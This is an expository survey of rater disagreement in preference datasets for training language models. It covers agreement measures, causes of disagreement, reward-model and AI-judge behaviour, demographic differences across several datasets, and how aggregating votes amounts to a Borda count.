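*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculated rater agreement for two datasets that still included the disagreements: MultiPref, with about 10,000 pairs of responses, and HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset with about 12,000. For *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), 32 trained raters judged 1,400 conversations from Anthropic's HH-RLHF again, this time with a "neutral" option.

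| Dataset | How raters answered | Ties | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, judged again by He and colleagues | Three raters choose A, B or neutral | Allowed | 80% of harmlessness verdicts and 77% of helpfulness verdicts match the majority |
| MultiPref | Four raters choose A or B, slightly or significantly better | Allowed | Weighted kappa 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2 | Three to five raters score each response from 1 to 5 | Equal scores count as a tie | Weighted kappa 0.389 |
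| HelpSteer3-Preference | Three to five raters use a six-point comparison scale | Not allowed | Weighted kappa 0.890, after filtering |
| Research reports of Lv and colleagues | Three experts choose the better report | Apparently not allowed | Raw agreement 71.4%, kappa 0.428 |

The table's agreement measures differ, which is one reason it does not rank the datasets by quality. The HH-RLHF figures look higher than the 71.4% for research reports, but they are the share of verdicts that match the majority, and when three raters split, two of the three verdicts still match. If 77% of verdicts match the majority of three, any two raters agree only about 53% of the time. By the majority measure, the 71.4% for Lv and colleagues' experts would be 86%.

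Comparing agreement with chance can also make it look better than it is. In a study where three raters chose among four labels, all three agreed on 39.2% of samples. *SocialArena* (2026) calls this highly consistent because uniform guessing would produce 6.25%. But any two of these raters agreed only about 57% of the time, and raters who favoured some labels over others would agree more often than uniform guessers without looking at the responses.

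A tie option can raise or lower agreement. In a study by He and colleagues, raters chose "neutral" in 43.9% of harmlessness judgements and 31.1% of helpfulness judgements. Two raters who both see no difference will agree if they can say so, but only half the time if they must pick a winner. A tie option can also create disagreement, since one rater may call a tie where another has a slight preference.

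Filtering distorts agreement figures the most. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues kept the three verdicts on each pair that agreed most, and dropped the pair if any two of these were more than two points apart on a scale from −3 to 3. If three raters picked at random from the six options, this rule would discard 72% of their pairs. The weighted kappa of the rest would be about 0.8, because the three would have happened to favour the same side on nearly all of them. The dataset's kappa of 0.890 after filtering is therefore much less impressive than the same figure would be without the filter. NVIDIA's raters were surely not guessing, though, and the team also credits strict recruitment and quality control for the agreement.

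Agreement also depends on how different the responses are. Lv and colleagues discarded weak reports and had experts compare the two best reports for each question, because pairs with an obvious winner are of little use for training a model. Their experts would have agreed more often on easier pairs.

### Ten causes of disagreement

Zhang and colleagues studied disagreements between raters in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The datasets' makers had published only pooled labels, but they gave the team every individual verdict. The team selected pairs on which raters preferred different responses, leaving out those where every verdict was a tie or a slight preference. For HelpSteer2, they counted a one-point difference between the two responses' scores as a slight preference and a difference of two or more as a significant one.

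These "diverging preferences" made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. In 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, one rater significantly preferred the first response while another significantly preferred the second. These figures do not rule out rater error, since one dissenter is enough for a pair to count as diverging. If four raters each picked the better response 82% of the time, they would disagree on about 55% of pairs.

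The team read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories of causes for the disagreement. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset. One pair can have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one response describes the server and the other displays a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
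| Length | Asked whether a gold or silver necklace is the better gift, one response takes 356 words and the other 53 | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Two styles of hot pot appear in a numbered list or under headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes imitate the poem "Jabberwocky" in different ways | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | Only one explanation of Schrödinger's cat mentions the Copenhagen interpretation | 10% | 10% |
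| Refusal for safety | Asked how to discipline a pet physically, one response rejects the idea and the other offers methods | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | One response calls a garbled sum impossible to evaluate and the other interprets it | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | One response helps to design a video game about overthrowing the US government and the other declines | 5% | 4% |
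| Two kinds of refusal | Asked why Latinos are privileged, one response discusses privilege in general and the other rejects the premise | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Asked for a way to find a generator of a mathematical group, a response offers the sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both HelpSteer2 and MultiPref. Raters may favour longer responses on average, but individuals often disagree about how much detail they want. HelpSteer2 had no disagreements about safety, which may be because of its prompts, since some of MultiPref's came from Anthropic's harmlessness data.

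Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, and that more than 75% involve factors such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt. The claim about preferences is less well supported, because the researchers inferred causes by reading the responses, without asking the raters. Many pairs of responses differ in length, and a researcher looking for a cause will notice a 300-word difference even if the dissenting rater had misread the question. Errors are harder to spot than differences in length. The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study missed most factual errors, and researchers reading unfamiliar material could miss some too.

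The categories left some room for judgement. When the three researchers labelled the same pairs, their kappa for choosing exactly the same set of causes was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, which gave partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62. This agreement is enough to establish that length and format matter more often than refusals for lack of ability, but not whether length accounts for 38% or 44% of cases.

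Some disagreement between raters arises because individual raters are inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants repeated only 68% of their own choices after three days. Zhang and colleagues had no repeat ratings, so they could not subtract this inconsistency from the disagreement they measured.

### How models treat divided raters

A reward model ideally gives two responses very different scores when raters agree on a winner, and similar scores when raters are divided. Zhang and colleagues tested for this by training reward models on each dataset, using either the majority label or every individual verdict.

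One model, trained to predict the pooled HelpSteer2 scores, scored the two responses in a pair an average of 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on a winner and 0.86 points apart when most called a tie. The average gap was 1.22 points when raters disagreed about which response was better, and 1.34 when there were strong preferences on both sides. The model therefore gave more widely separated scores when raters strongly disagreed than when they saw little difference.

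The team also tested whether developers could use a small gap between a reward model's scores for two responses to predict strong disagreement among raters. They repeatedly compared a strongly divided pair of responses with another pair and checked how often the divided pair had the smaller gap. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Standard reward models, including two large public ones, were right between 40% and 49% of the time, and training on every verdict did not help. Reward models that predict a distribution of scores did better.

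AI judges also tended to pick a winner when raters disagreed. The team gave a judge the instructions used in Arena-Hard, an automated test that imitates Arena's comparisons. On MultiPref, the judge picked a winner about as often when raters diverged (73.8% of pairs) as when they agreed (73.1%), and less often when most raters called a tie (42.6%). The pattern was weaker in HelpSteer2, where the judge picked a winner in 57.3% of diverging pairs, 64.6% of agreed pairs and 51.9% of ties.

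When raters were divided between a response that complied with a risky request and one that refused, the judge picked the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Between two refusals, it tended to favour one that encouraged the user to seek professional help (77% wins) and to mark down one that plainly stated it could not comply (22% wins). For underspecified prompts, it gave an average score of 8.48 out of 10 to responses that covered several interpretations and 6.94 to those that asked for clarification. These results come from judges of the GPT-4o generation, and newer ones may behave differently.

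Such habits can distort a comparison of models. Zhang and colleagues searched WildBench, a benchmark built from real users' prompts, for the 5% of prompts most likely to divide people. Of these 50 prompts, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and the benchmark's AI judge favoured compliance every time. In another six, one model asked for clarification, and that model lost five times. If a company wants its model to refuse borderline requests, or to ask before guessing, the model would score lower for following that policy.

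The team recommends removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks. That would make the scores fairer but also remove many of the cases where a model's policy matters most. A developer could instead keep these prompts in a separate test and have raters judge the responses against a written norm. The test would then measure whether the model follows the chosen policy, which raters can judge even if they dislike the policy.

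### Stating the purpose of a prompt

About a fifth of the disagreements in both datasets involved an underspecified task. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* that most preference questions have this problem to some degree. They borrow a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen, who called a value judgement "basic" if it is supposed to hold under all conceivable circumstances. Few judgements of AI responses are basic in this sense. The better answer to a medical question, for example, may depend on whether the user is a doctor.

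Pitis and colleagues describe this with a version of the Bradley-Terry formula in which a response's score depends on what the user intends:

P(rater prefers A | intent i) = σ(u(i, A) − u(i, B))

How useful a response is depends on the user's intent, which raters have to infer because they see only the prompt. In a hypothetical example, a user asks for an explanation of photosynthesis, and response A is simple while response B is technical. A is 2 points more useful than B if the user is a child and 2 points less useful if the user is a biology student. Raters who know that the user is a child pick A 88% of the time, so two of them agree in 0.88² + 0.12², or 79%, of cases. If half of the raters assume the user is a child and half assume a student, A gets half the votes and agreement falls to 50%, even though the raters' tastes haven't changed.

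The same reasoning divides a reward model's error into two parts. Let Δ be the true difference in usefulness between A and B, let Δ̂ be the model's estimate of it, let c be the true context and let ĉ be the context that the model assumes. Then

|Δ(c) − Δ̂(ĉ)| ≤ |Δ(c) − Δ̂(c)| + |Δ̂(c) − Δ̂(ĉ)|

The first term on the right is the error the model would make even if it were given the context, and the second is the effect of assuming the wrong context. Stating the context removes the second term. Pitis and colleagues suggest that some of the money spent on ranking responses to ambiguous prompts would be better spent on writing down the context.

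To test whether models can use context, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in which changing the context reverses the preference. In one, a student asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. An essay about vitamins and the topping's history is better for a nutrition class, while one about sales is better for a business competition. When people judged 100 examples with the context stated, they chose the intended response 97% of the time if the context was a short criterion and 95% if it was a scenario. This shows that context can settle a choice, but not that it improves agreement on ordinary data, because the researchers designed the examples to be easy once the context was known and did not ask people to judge them without it.

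*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) compared raters' judgments with and without context about the user. It used 3,580 prompts from five benchmarks, of which GPT-4o classed 76% as open-ended, 19% as subjective and 18% as incomplete. AI models then wrote follow-up questions and possible user answers to serve as context. For "Is coffee good for you?", one question asked whether the user had hypertension, and the answer was yes. Three people judged each pair of responses, either with this context or without it, and chose A, B or a tie.

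When only the raters received the context and the responses stayed the same, the share of verdicts matching the majority rose from 70.7% to 75.0% for one pair of models, from 66.0% to 71.3% for a second and from 71.3% to 74.0% for a third. None of these increases was statistically significant. Another increase, of 8.7 points, was significant, but in that case the models had also received the context before writing their responses, so the responses had changed too.

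Even the higher figures are low for this measure, because three people choosing at random between two responses would match their own majority 75% of the time. With three equally likely answers, they would match it 63% of the time. Without a correction for chance, it is hard to tell how much more the raters in either condition agreed than they would have by guessing.

Unlike the other raters, those with context also had to check each response against each of the user's requirements (up to ten) before giving an overall verdict. Hosking and colleagues had found that a checklist can change how raters weigh faults, so the checking may have raised agreement as much as the context did. It probably also partly explains why raters with context mentioned style less often and content more often when they justified their choices.

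Stating the purpose therefore probably helps raters agree, but the direct evidence from people is weak. Lv and colleagues' experiment offers some indirect support, because what made a research report good seems to have depended on the question. General criteria predicted their experts' choices 48.8% of the time, about as well as guessing, while their trained model, which wrote separate criteria for each question, reached 65.7%. However, in two of Malaviya and colleagues' three comparisons, ties became more common once raters knew what the user wanted, perhaps because both responses were good enough.

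### Disagreement as error and as information

Traditionally, people who labelled text for computer programs treated disagreement as error. They assumed each item had one correct label, so if two raters disagreed, at least one was wrong. The remedy was to train raters better, clarify the guidelines, and take a majority vote on whatever disagreement remained. RLHF inherited this approach along with the practice of pooling labels.

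*Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites a 2015 article by Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty for the view that disagreement can reflect an ambiguous text, a subjective question or a difference in values. On this view, an even split among raters is useful information about the item, and a developer who replaces it with a single label loses that information.

The older view fits questions that have a right answer. In the doctor's letter example, a rater who approves the wrong advice about the tablets has missed an error, and the rater's perspective doesn't make that advice safer. The older view also fits prescriptive tasks, such as judging whether DeepMind's Sparrow had broken a specific rule.

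Aroyo and Welty's view fits the two "Jabberwocky" recipes, since no amount of training would reveal which one is correct. It also fits many disagreements about length, format and morals, which can also stem from national or demographic differences. The view covers underspecified prompts too, but there the disagreement is evidence about the prompt rather than the raters. A developer who mistook this disagreement for a difference in taste might build two versions of a model when a clarifying question would have been enough.

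Some disagreement fits neither view. Two raters could see the same small advantage in a response and still give different verdicts, because one needs a larger advantage before naming a winner. Ten of He and colleagues' raters judged both helpfulness and harmlessness, and those who often chose "neutral" in one task tended to do so in the other. The correlation was 0.73, but its size is uncertain with only ten people.

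The same study tested how well an AI model could predict individual verdicts. A model given examples of a rater's past judgements was 2.8 percentage points more accurate on harmlessness, and 4.4 on helpfulness, than one given another rater's. This suggests that some differences between raters are consistent enough to learn. But the model was not clearly more accurate than always guessing the rater's most common answer, so much of what it learned may have been how often each rater says "neutral".

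A developer can often find out why raters disagree about a pair of responses. They can show the dissenting rater the suspected error to see whether the rater missed it, state who the user is to see whether the prompt was unclear, and ask again a week later to see whether the choice was a whim. If raters still disagree after all three, they probably want different things. Testing every pair this way would take too long, but testing a few hundred would give a rough estimate of how common each kind of disagreement is in the whole dataset.

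NVIDIA's filter does not distinguish between causes of disagreement. Wang and colleagues removed pairs with large disagreements because they thought the task was probably too subjective or some raters had missed something important. Dropping a pair is reasonable if raters missed something and nobody can recheck it. But dropping pairs because the task is subjective hides from the developer where users want different things, and the remaining data makes people look more alike than they are.

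## Differences between groups of raters

Raters' preferences may vary by country, age or politics, or just from person to person. A developer could adjust the model for each country if preferences depend mostly on country. But if they vary mostly from person to person, knowing a user's country does little to predict which response that user would prefer.

Statisticians separate the two by splitting the variance in people's ratings:

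total variance = variance between group averages + average variance within groups

Suppose two equally large groups rate the harm in a response on a 100-point scale. One group averages 45 and the other 55, and the ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 20. The variance between the groups is 5², or 25, and the variance within them is 20², or 400. Group membership therefore accounts for 25/425, or 6%, of the total variance. About 31% of the group with the lower average would still rate the response above the other group's average.

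### Safety ratings in DICES

Estimating these variances takes many ratings of the same item, but most datasets have only three to five. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) has far more. Its raters judged conversations in which people had tried to provoke a now-obsolete chatbot into saying something unsafe. They answered yes, no or unsure when asked whether each conversation contained harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political positions or breaches of policy.

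Many of the conversations are mild. In an example that *SimBench* (2025) reproduces, the user says they are fine, and the chatbot replies that they don't have to talk to it if they don't want to. Raters had to decide whether this was unsafe for any reason. One rater could find the reply considerate and another manipulative.

DICES has two parts. In the larger, 173 raters in the United States and India each judged some of 990 conversations. In the smaller, 123 Americans each judged all 350 conversations, so differences between their ratings cannot come from having seen different material. Aroyo and colleagues then removed 19 of the 123 for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The same-label rule could also exclude a very permissive rater who meant every answer.

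The team measured agreement among raters of the same race in two ways, and the results differed. Latino raters agreed significantly more than other groups on a measure of inter-rater reliability. But when agreement was measured as the share of raters who chose the most popular answer, White raters agreed most and multiracial raters least. This can happen if one group calls nearly everything safe, because its most popular answer then has a large share even if the group agrees little beyond chance. Neither measure shows whether one group considers more conversations unsafe than another.

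Even 104 raters are few once researchers combine characteristics. Five racial groups and three age groups make 15 combinations, with an average of seven people in each. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), a statistical analysis of safety ratings by race, gender, age and education, has the same problem. For one combination that includes Latino raters, the estimated effect is −0.02 with an interval from −3.8 to 3.1, so the effect could be positive or negative.

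### PRISM and Community Alignment

PRISM (Kirk et al., 2024) has 1,500 raters, but each wrote their own prompts and nobody else judged the responses. So if older and younger raters chose different kinds of responses, they might have different tastes or might have asked about different things.

Community Alignment partly avoids this problem. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, hired raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Some prompts came from the raters and others from the researchers, who showed 2,582 of them to at least ten people each.

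| Collection | Raters | People judging each prompt or conversation | Typical conversations per rater | Share not in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES, smaller part | 104 after filtering | 104 | 350 | None |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 1 | 6 | 1% |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts | 26 | 66% |

Before building the dataset, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people, with a nationally representative sample from each of the five countries. For each of 20 everyday prompts, participants chose one of four responses. Two expressed opposite values, one was balanced, and one was a Llama model's default response. Most of the prompts concerned two contrasts from research on global values: religion and tradition versus reason and social change, and economic and physical security versus individual autonomy. In the team's example, a response to someone struggling with a loss might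 mention the support of faith or the time that healing takes.

The team scored a traditional choice 0, a balanced one 0.5 and a secular one 1, then averaged each person's scores. They did the same for the other contrast. In all five countries the averages centred near the balanced position, but a substantial share of people leaned clearly towards each combination of values. Nationality therefore cannot explain most of the disagreement between people in the same country.

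But some of the spread must be chance, because each person saw only about seven prompts for each contrast. If people picked at random among the three scored responses, their averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.15, so roughly a third of them would average below 0.35 or above 0.65 and appear to have a leaning.

Language models varied much less than people. When 21 models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their responses leaned secular and towards autonomy, but only 41% of people's scores did. Raters comparing these models' responses would seldom see a traditional one. If a model gives a traditional answer 4% of the time, only 15% of sets of four responses will include at least one (1 − 0.96⁴ ≈ 0.15). The average share across the models in the study was also 15%.

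To get more variety, the team used what they call negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. They had a single model write all four responses together, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The share of sets with a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a response that emphasized security rose from 30% to 53%. For the first turn of each conversation in Community Alignment, the model wrote three responses this way and the team added a default response as the fourth.

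The variety has a cost, since this method also produced the off-topic advice about sustainability that raters marked down.

### A separate slope for each rater

Community Alignment contains enough judgements from each person to estimate individual tastes. Movva and colleagues did this with a mixed-effects model, which extends their regression for a single feature by giving each rater r a separate slope:

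P(rater r picks A) = σ(α + βᵣz + γℓ), where βᵣ ~ Normal(β, τ²)

As before, z is how much more of the feature response A has than response B, and ℓ is the difference in length. β is the average slope, and τ is the standard deviation of the slopes. If τ were zero, everyone would have the same preference for the feature.

The team fitted a regression to each rater's choices and recorded how uncertain each slope was. They then estimated how much the slopes varied between raters beyond what that uncertainty would produce. Without this step, a rater with few judgements could by chance seem to have unusual tastes.

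Raters differed most over whether responses used paragraphs instead of lists. The average slope was −0.37, so a response with one standard deviation more prose has a 41% chance of being chosen over an otherwise equal one. Slopes varied across raters with a standard deviation (τ) of 0.42, so a rater one standard deviation below the average would choose the response with more prose 31% of the time, and a rater one standard deviation above it would do so 51% of the time. The team's estimate that 18% of raters prefer paragraphs is the share of this bell curve of slopes that lies above zero.

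Many of those raters barely have a preference. On the same curve, only about 9% of all raters would pick the response with more prose at least 55% of the time. The figures depend on slopes following a bell curve, which they may not do if, for example, a small minority strongly dislikes lists.

No other feature divided raters nearly as much, and the next-largest τ was 0.22. Learning each rater's slope for prose improved predictions only slightly. After learning from 16 of a rater's conversations, the model scored up to 1.1 points higher on new ones, on a measure where guessing scores 50 and perfect prediction scores 100.

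The team tested for group differences by replacing the individual slopes with one slope per group and checking whether this predicted choices better than a single slope for everyone. Preference for prose over lists varied with age, education and gender. Views on cultural or spiritual reflections varied with politics and education, and views on traditional, cautious choices varied with country. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but in a dataset this large even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. The team kept only English conversations, so the country differences may not hold for people who write in Hindi or French.

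### Age and country in HUMAINE

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a Prolific project that measured how much a model's popularity depends on who is judging. Prolific sells access to study participants, and the three researchers work there. They used its platform to recruit 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, with quotas for 22 groups defined by country, age, ethnicity and politics. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous models for at least three turns, then picked a winner or called a tie, both overall and on four separate qualities.

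The team extended the Bradley-Terry formula to allow for ties and for group tastes. Each of the 28 models has an overall score, which the formula adjusts for the rater's groups:

score for this rater = overall score + (age adjustment + ethnicity adjustment + politics adjustment) / √3

The team estimated all the adjustments together, so the formula can separate the effects of age and politics even if older people in the sample are more conservative. The team then weighted the groups to match census figures.

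Age made the largest difference. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, a 2025 model from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 or over. In the UK, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Older participants also judged more comparisons to be ties (12.5%, against 9.7% for the youngest group).

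Ranks can exaggerate such differences. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a small change in score could move one of them several places. Participants also chose their own topics, so the age gap may reflect what people asked about rather than different tastes. If younger people asked for jokes and older people for medical information, they could rank the models differently while agreeing about what makes a good joke or a good medical answer. Having people of all ages judge the same conversations would show whether their tastes differ.

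The HUMAINE project covered 51 models by June 2026, according to Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*. DeepSeek's models and Qwen's flagship ranked three to four places higher in the United States than in the UK, while Claude Opus and OpenAI's chat models ranked three to four places higher in the UK. But the report estimates that demographics explain only about 1% of how people judge.

Two groups of raters can rank models differently even when group membership barely predicts an individual rater's choice. If 52% of younger raters and 48% of older raters prefer model X to model Y, X ranks above Y among the young and below it among the old. But guessing a rater's choice from their age would be right only 52% of the time, barely better than tossing a coin.

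The 1% figure describes only how well demographics predict how much raters write in their optional comments. Prolific also sorted votes by judging style, such as whether the winner was better on every quality or only on some, and found an association between style and demographics of about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Neither result directly measures how much demographics affect which response raters prefer.

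Individuals were more consistent in their style. Among 9,681 people who made at least two comparisons, someone who had used one style of judging was on average 2.7 times as likely to use it again as would be expected by chance. A rater's history also helped predict whether they would call a tie, but not which response they would choose.

### The ceiling of 66%

Prolific predicted which of two responses a rater would prefer with about 66% accuracy, using measures of the conversation such as length, flattery and an AI model's ratings of quality. Having an AI judge read both responses changed the accuracy by about one percentage point, even when the judge also saw the rater's past reasoning.

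The remaining 34% could be personal taste that Prolific's measures miss, or inconsistency. Telling these apart would require asking people to repeat their choices, which Prolific acknowledges it has not done. If HUMAINE's participants would repeat only 68% of their choices, as people did in the small study of their own ChatGPT questions, and had a moderate preference in every pair, even a perfect predictor would be right only about 80% of the time.

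Prolific also found that a single factor, which it interprets as a general impression of which model was better, accounts for 65% of the variance in participants' five ratings. It thinks the closeness to 66% is probably not a coincidence, but the two percentages measure different things. A predictor that perfectly identified each participant's general impression would predict the winner nearly every time, whatever share of the variance that impression explained.

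Prolific benefits if developers believe they need large, carefully recruited samples. The finding that demographics reveal little about individuals is harder to dismiss as marketing, because it weakens one reason to buy such samples. However, outsiders can check only part of the analysis because Prolific does not release the conversations.

### When groups understand a question differently

Comparisons between groups assume that a rating measures the same thing in every group. Ghafouri and colleagues discuss this property, which psychologists call measurement invariance. Ratings of helpfulness may lack it, because one person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive.

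Suppose a user has just received a cancer diagnosis. Response A explains the treatments, and response B offers comfort. One group of raters gives A 4.5 out of 5 for helpfulness and B 2.5, and another group does the reverse. The groups may want different things from a chatbot, or they may want the same thing but use the word "helpful" differently.

A developer could ask both groups how informative and how supportive each response is, and which one they would rather receive. If most people in both groups would rather receive response A, the groups probably rated helpfulness differently because they understood the word "helpful" differently. If the groups agree that A is more informative and B more supportive but still choose different responses, they probably value different things.

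Tests of consistency cannot reveal the problem, so Ghafouri and colleagues recommend three other methods.

*Differential item functioning* analysis tests whether people from different groups rate particular items differently even when their ratings are similar overall. A researcher could match raters in two countries by their average helpfulness score across 50 responses, then check whether one country's raters still score the comforting responses higher. If they do, the researcher knows that the groups differ on comforting responses, but not yet whether they understand "helpful" differently or value comfort differently.

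*Factor analysis across groups* shows which ratings rise and fall together in each group. If ratings for "helpful" track those for "informative" in one group and those for "supportive" in another, the two groups probably mean different things by "helpful".

In *cognitive interviews*, researchers ask raters to explain how they understood the question and reached their answer. The interviews are slow, but they can reveal a misunderstanding that the statistics only suggest.

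Prolific has run a factor analysis of this kind. The links between each rating and the general impression differed by less than 0.04 between age groups, ethnic groups and the two countries, and Prolific concludes that all these groups use the ratings in the same way. This is good evidence against large differences. But if people everywhere decide which model they liked and then rate it higher on every quality, the links will look alike even if "trust" means honesty to one group and caution to another.

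A developer can offer different responses to groups of raters who disagree because their values differ, but should rewrite the question if the groups only understood it differently.

### Whether representative raters make a norm legitimate

A sample good for comparing groups may not represent the public. Aroyo and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of Asian, Black, Latino and White raters so that each group would be large enough to study. A representative sample would match each group's share of the population. Some people think norms drawn from a representative sample would be a more legitimate basis for governing a model than norms written by a company.

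Kraus and Kroll (2025) make a limited version of this case in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*. They argue that where users need to agree with a model's decisions, such as what counts as toxic, developers should train and test it on judgements that represent those users. As a warning, they retell a story about researchers who classified television programmes by violence and concentrated on getting their raters to agree. The researchers ended up with *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a result few viewers would accept.

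Supporters can add that somebody has to choose the norms. If the public does not, a company's employees or whichever contractors a vendor happens to hire will, and neither group has an obvious right to decide for everyone else.

One objection is that samples are rarely as representative as they sound. Researchers usually match the population on a few characteristics, such as age and ethnicity. If these characteristics are poor predictors of how someone judges responses, a panel could match the census perfectly and still be more patient or more trusting of AI than the public. People who sign up for paid online studies may well differ in such ways. A random sample would tend to match the public even on characteristics nobody thought to measure, but only if most of the people invited took part.

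A deeper objection is that a popular norm can still be unfair. Most people will never be the target of a slur against a small minority, so tolerating it does them no harm. In a representative sample of 1,000 people, a group that makes up 1% of the population would have about ten members, whose votes would hardly affect the result even though they have the most at stake.

Whoever designs the study also keeps a good deal of power. Researchers choose the prompts and responses, and the survey by Zhang and colleagues shows how easily a set of responses can leave out what many people want. A company can also write the norms before it consults the public. OpenAI's 2025 collective alignment study, for example, compared public judgements with the Model Spec. Such a comparison can expose rules that most people reject, but the company still decides whether to change them.

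Judgements from a representative sample of raters are good evidence of what the public would accept. This evidence matters most for questions such as tone or political balance, where public acceptance is much of the aim. It is a weaker basis for rules that protect a minority. A company could claim more legitimacy if it let participants propose questions, gave the people most affected a separate say, and committed in advance to publicly explaining any decision to overrule their judgements.

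## Combining many raters' judgements into one score

Even carefully recruited raters will disagree about some responses, but a reward model gives each response only one score. The developer therefore has to combine their votes, and two reasonable methods can produce different rankings from the same votes.

Suppose three of five raters prefer response A to response B. If a developer takes a majority vote, the label records only that A won, just as it would if all five had agreed. If the developer keeps every vote as a separate training example, A wins three and B wins two. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these votes alone would score A 0.41 higher than B, which corresponds to a 60% win rate for A. Averaging numerical scores preserves how strongly raters felt, but it assumes that one rater's 4 means the same as another's.

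The developer can also drop the pair. Zhang and colleagues, who studied why raters disagree in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, note that HelpSteer2's main release left out samples with high disagreement.

### Ranking by average win rate

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a reward model trained on judgements from raters who want different things ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by their average win rate against all the others.

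In an invented case, 60% of raters rank A over B over C, and the other 40% rank B over C over A. The table shows how often each response wins.

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

A beats both B and C 60 to 40. B loses to A but always beats C, because both groups prefer B to C. B therefore has the highest average win rate, and the reward model ranks it first.

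Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these votes gives scores of about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. With these scores, the formula predicts that B will beat A 58% of the time, although only 40% of raters chose B over A. This happens because the best fit makes each response's average predicted win rate equal its actual average, which is 70% for B and 60% for A. B's predicted average can be higher than A's only if B's score is higher. A would overtake B only if more than two-thirds of the raters favoured A.

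The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model that can give each response any score. A would instead come first if raters compared A with B more than twice as often as they compared each of the other pairs, or if C were not included. Real datasets often have only two responses per prompt, and the reward model has to generalise across prompts, so Borda count describes its behaviour only approximately.

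The order also changes if the developer pools the votes before training. If each pair gets the majority label, A beats both B and C and comes first. If the developer keeps only unanimous pairs, only the comparison of B with C remains, so the data don't determine A's score.

### Whether putting B first is a fault

Under majority rule, A should win, because most raters prefer A to B and most prefer A to C. A model that favours B therefore goes against a majority. But 40% of raters rank A last and none rank B last, so a developer who mainly wants to avoid responses that many users dislike has good reason to choose B.

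Another standard is average benefit to users, but the rankings do not contain enough information to measure it. The invented scores below, out of 5, fit the same rankings in both cases.

| Case | Scores from the 60% (A, B, C) | Scores from the 40% (A, B, C) | Averages (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 40% strongly dislike A | 5, 4, 1 | 1, 5, 3 | 3.4, 4.4, 1.8 |
| The 60% strongly prefer A | 5, 2, 1 | 3, 5, 4 | 4.2, 3.2, 2.2 |

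B has the highest average in the first case and A in the second, yet every pairwise vote is the same in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always rank options correctly by average benefit using comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of an assistant that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training a reward model on users' votes leads the assistant to mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money. Majority rule has the same flaw. Giving more weight to strong feelings would help here, but they warn that catering to whoever holds the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

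Pooling does much less harm when raters disagree only because they make random errors. If the errors are independent and equally large for every response, the reward model generally ranks responses by their average benefit. Pooling does more harm when the disagreement depends on the response, such as when one group needs something that another finds tedious.

Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. In the invented case, A's supporters could put A first if just over a third of them voted for C over B despite preferring B. A contractor judging isolated pairs has little chance to plan this, but an organised group of users on a public voting site might be able to.

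### When several responses are acceptable

A pairwise comparison without a tie option always produces a winner, even if the rater would have been happy with either response. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) measured how often this might matter. In the study, 20 Malaysians judged AI responses to questions about local subjects such as religion, language and work. Each of the 107 prompts had three responses, and three of the participants marked each response as acceptable or not.

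For 79% of the prompts, at least two responses each won approval from two or more of the three participants. A developer who kept only the most accepted response would discard the other approved ones. For a question about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three participants accepted some practical advice, and two also accepted a response that weighed moral principle against the user's career.

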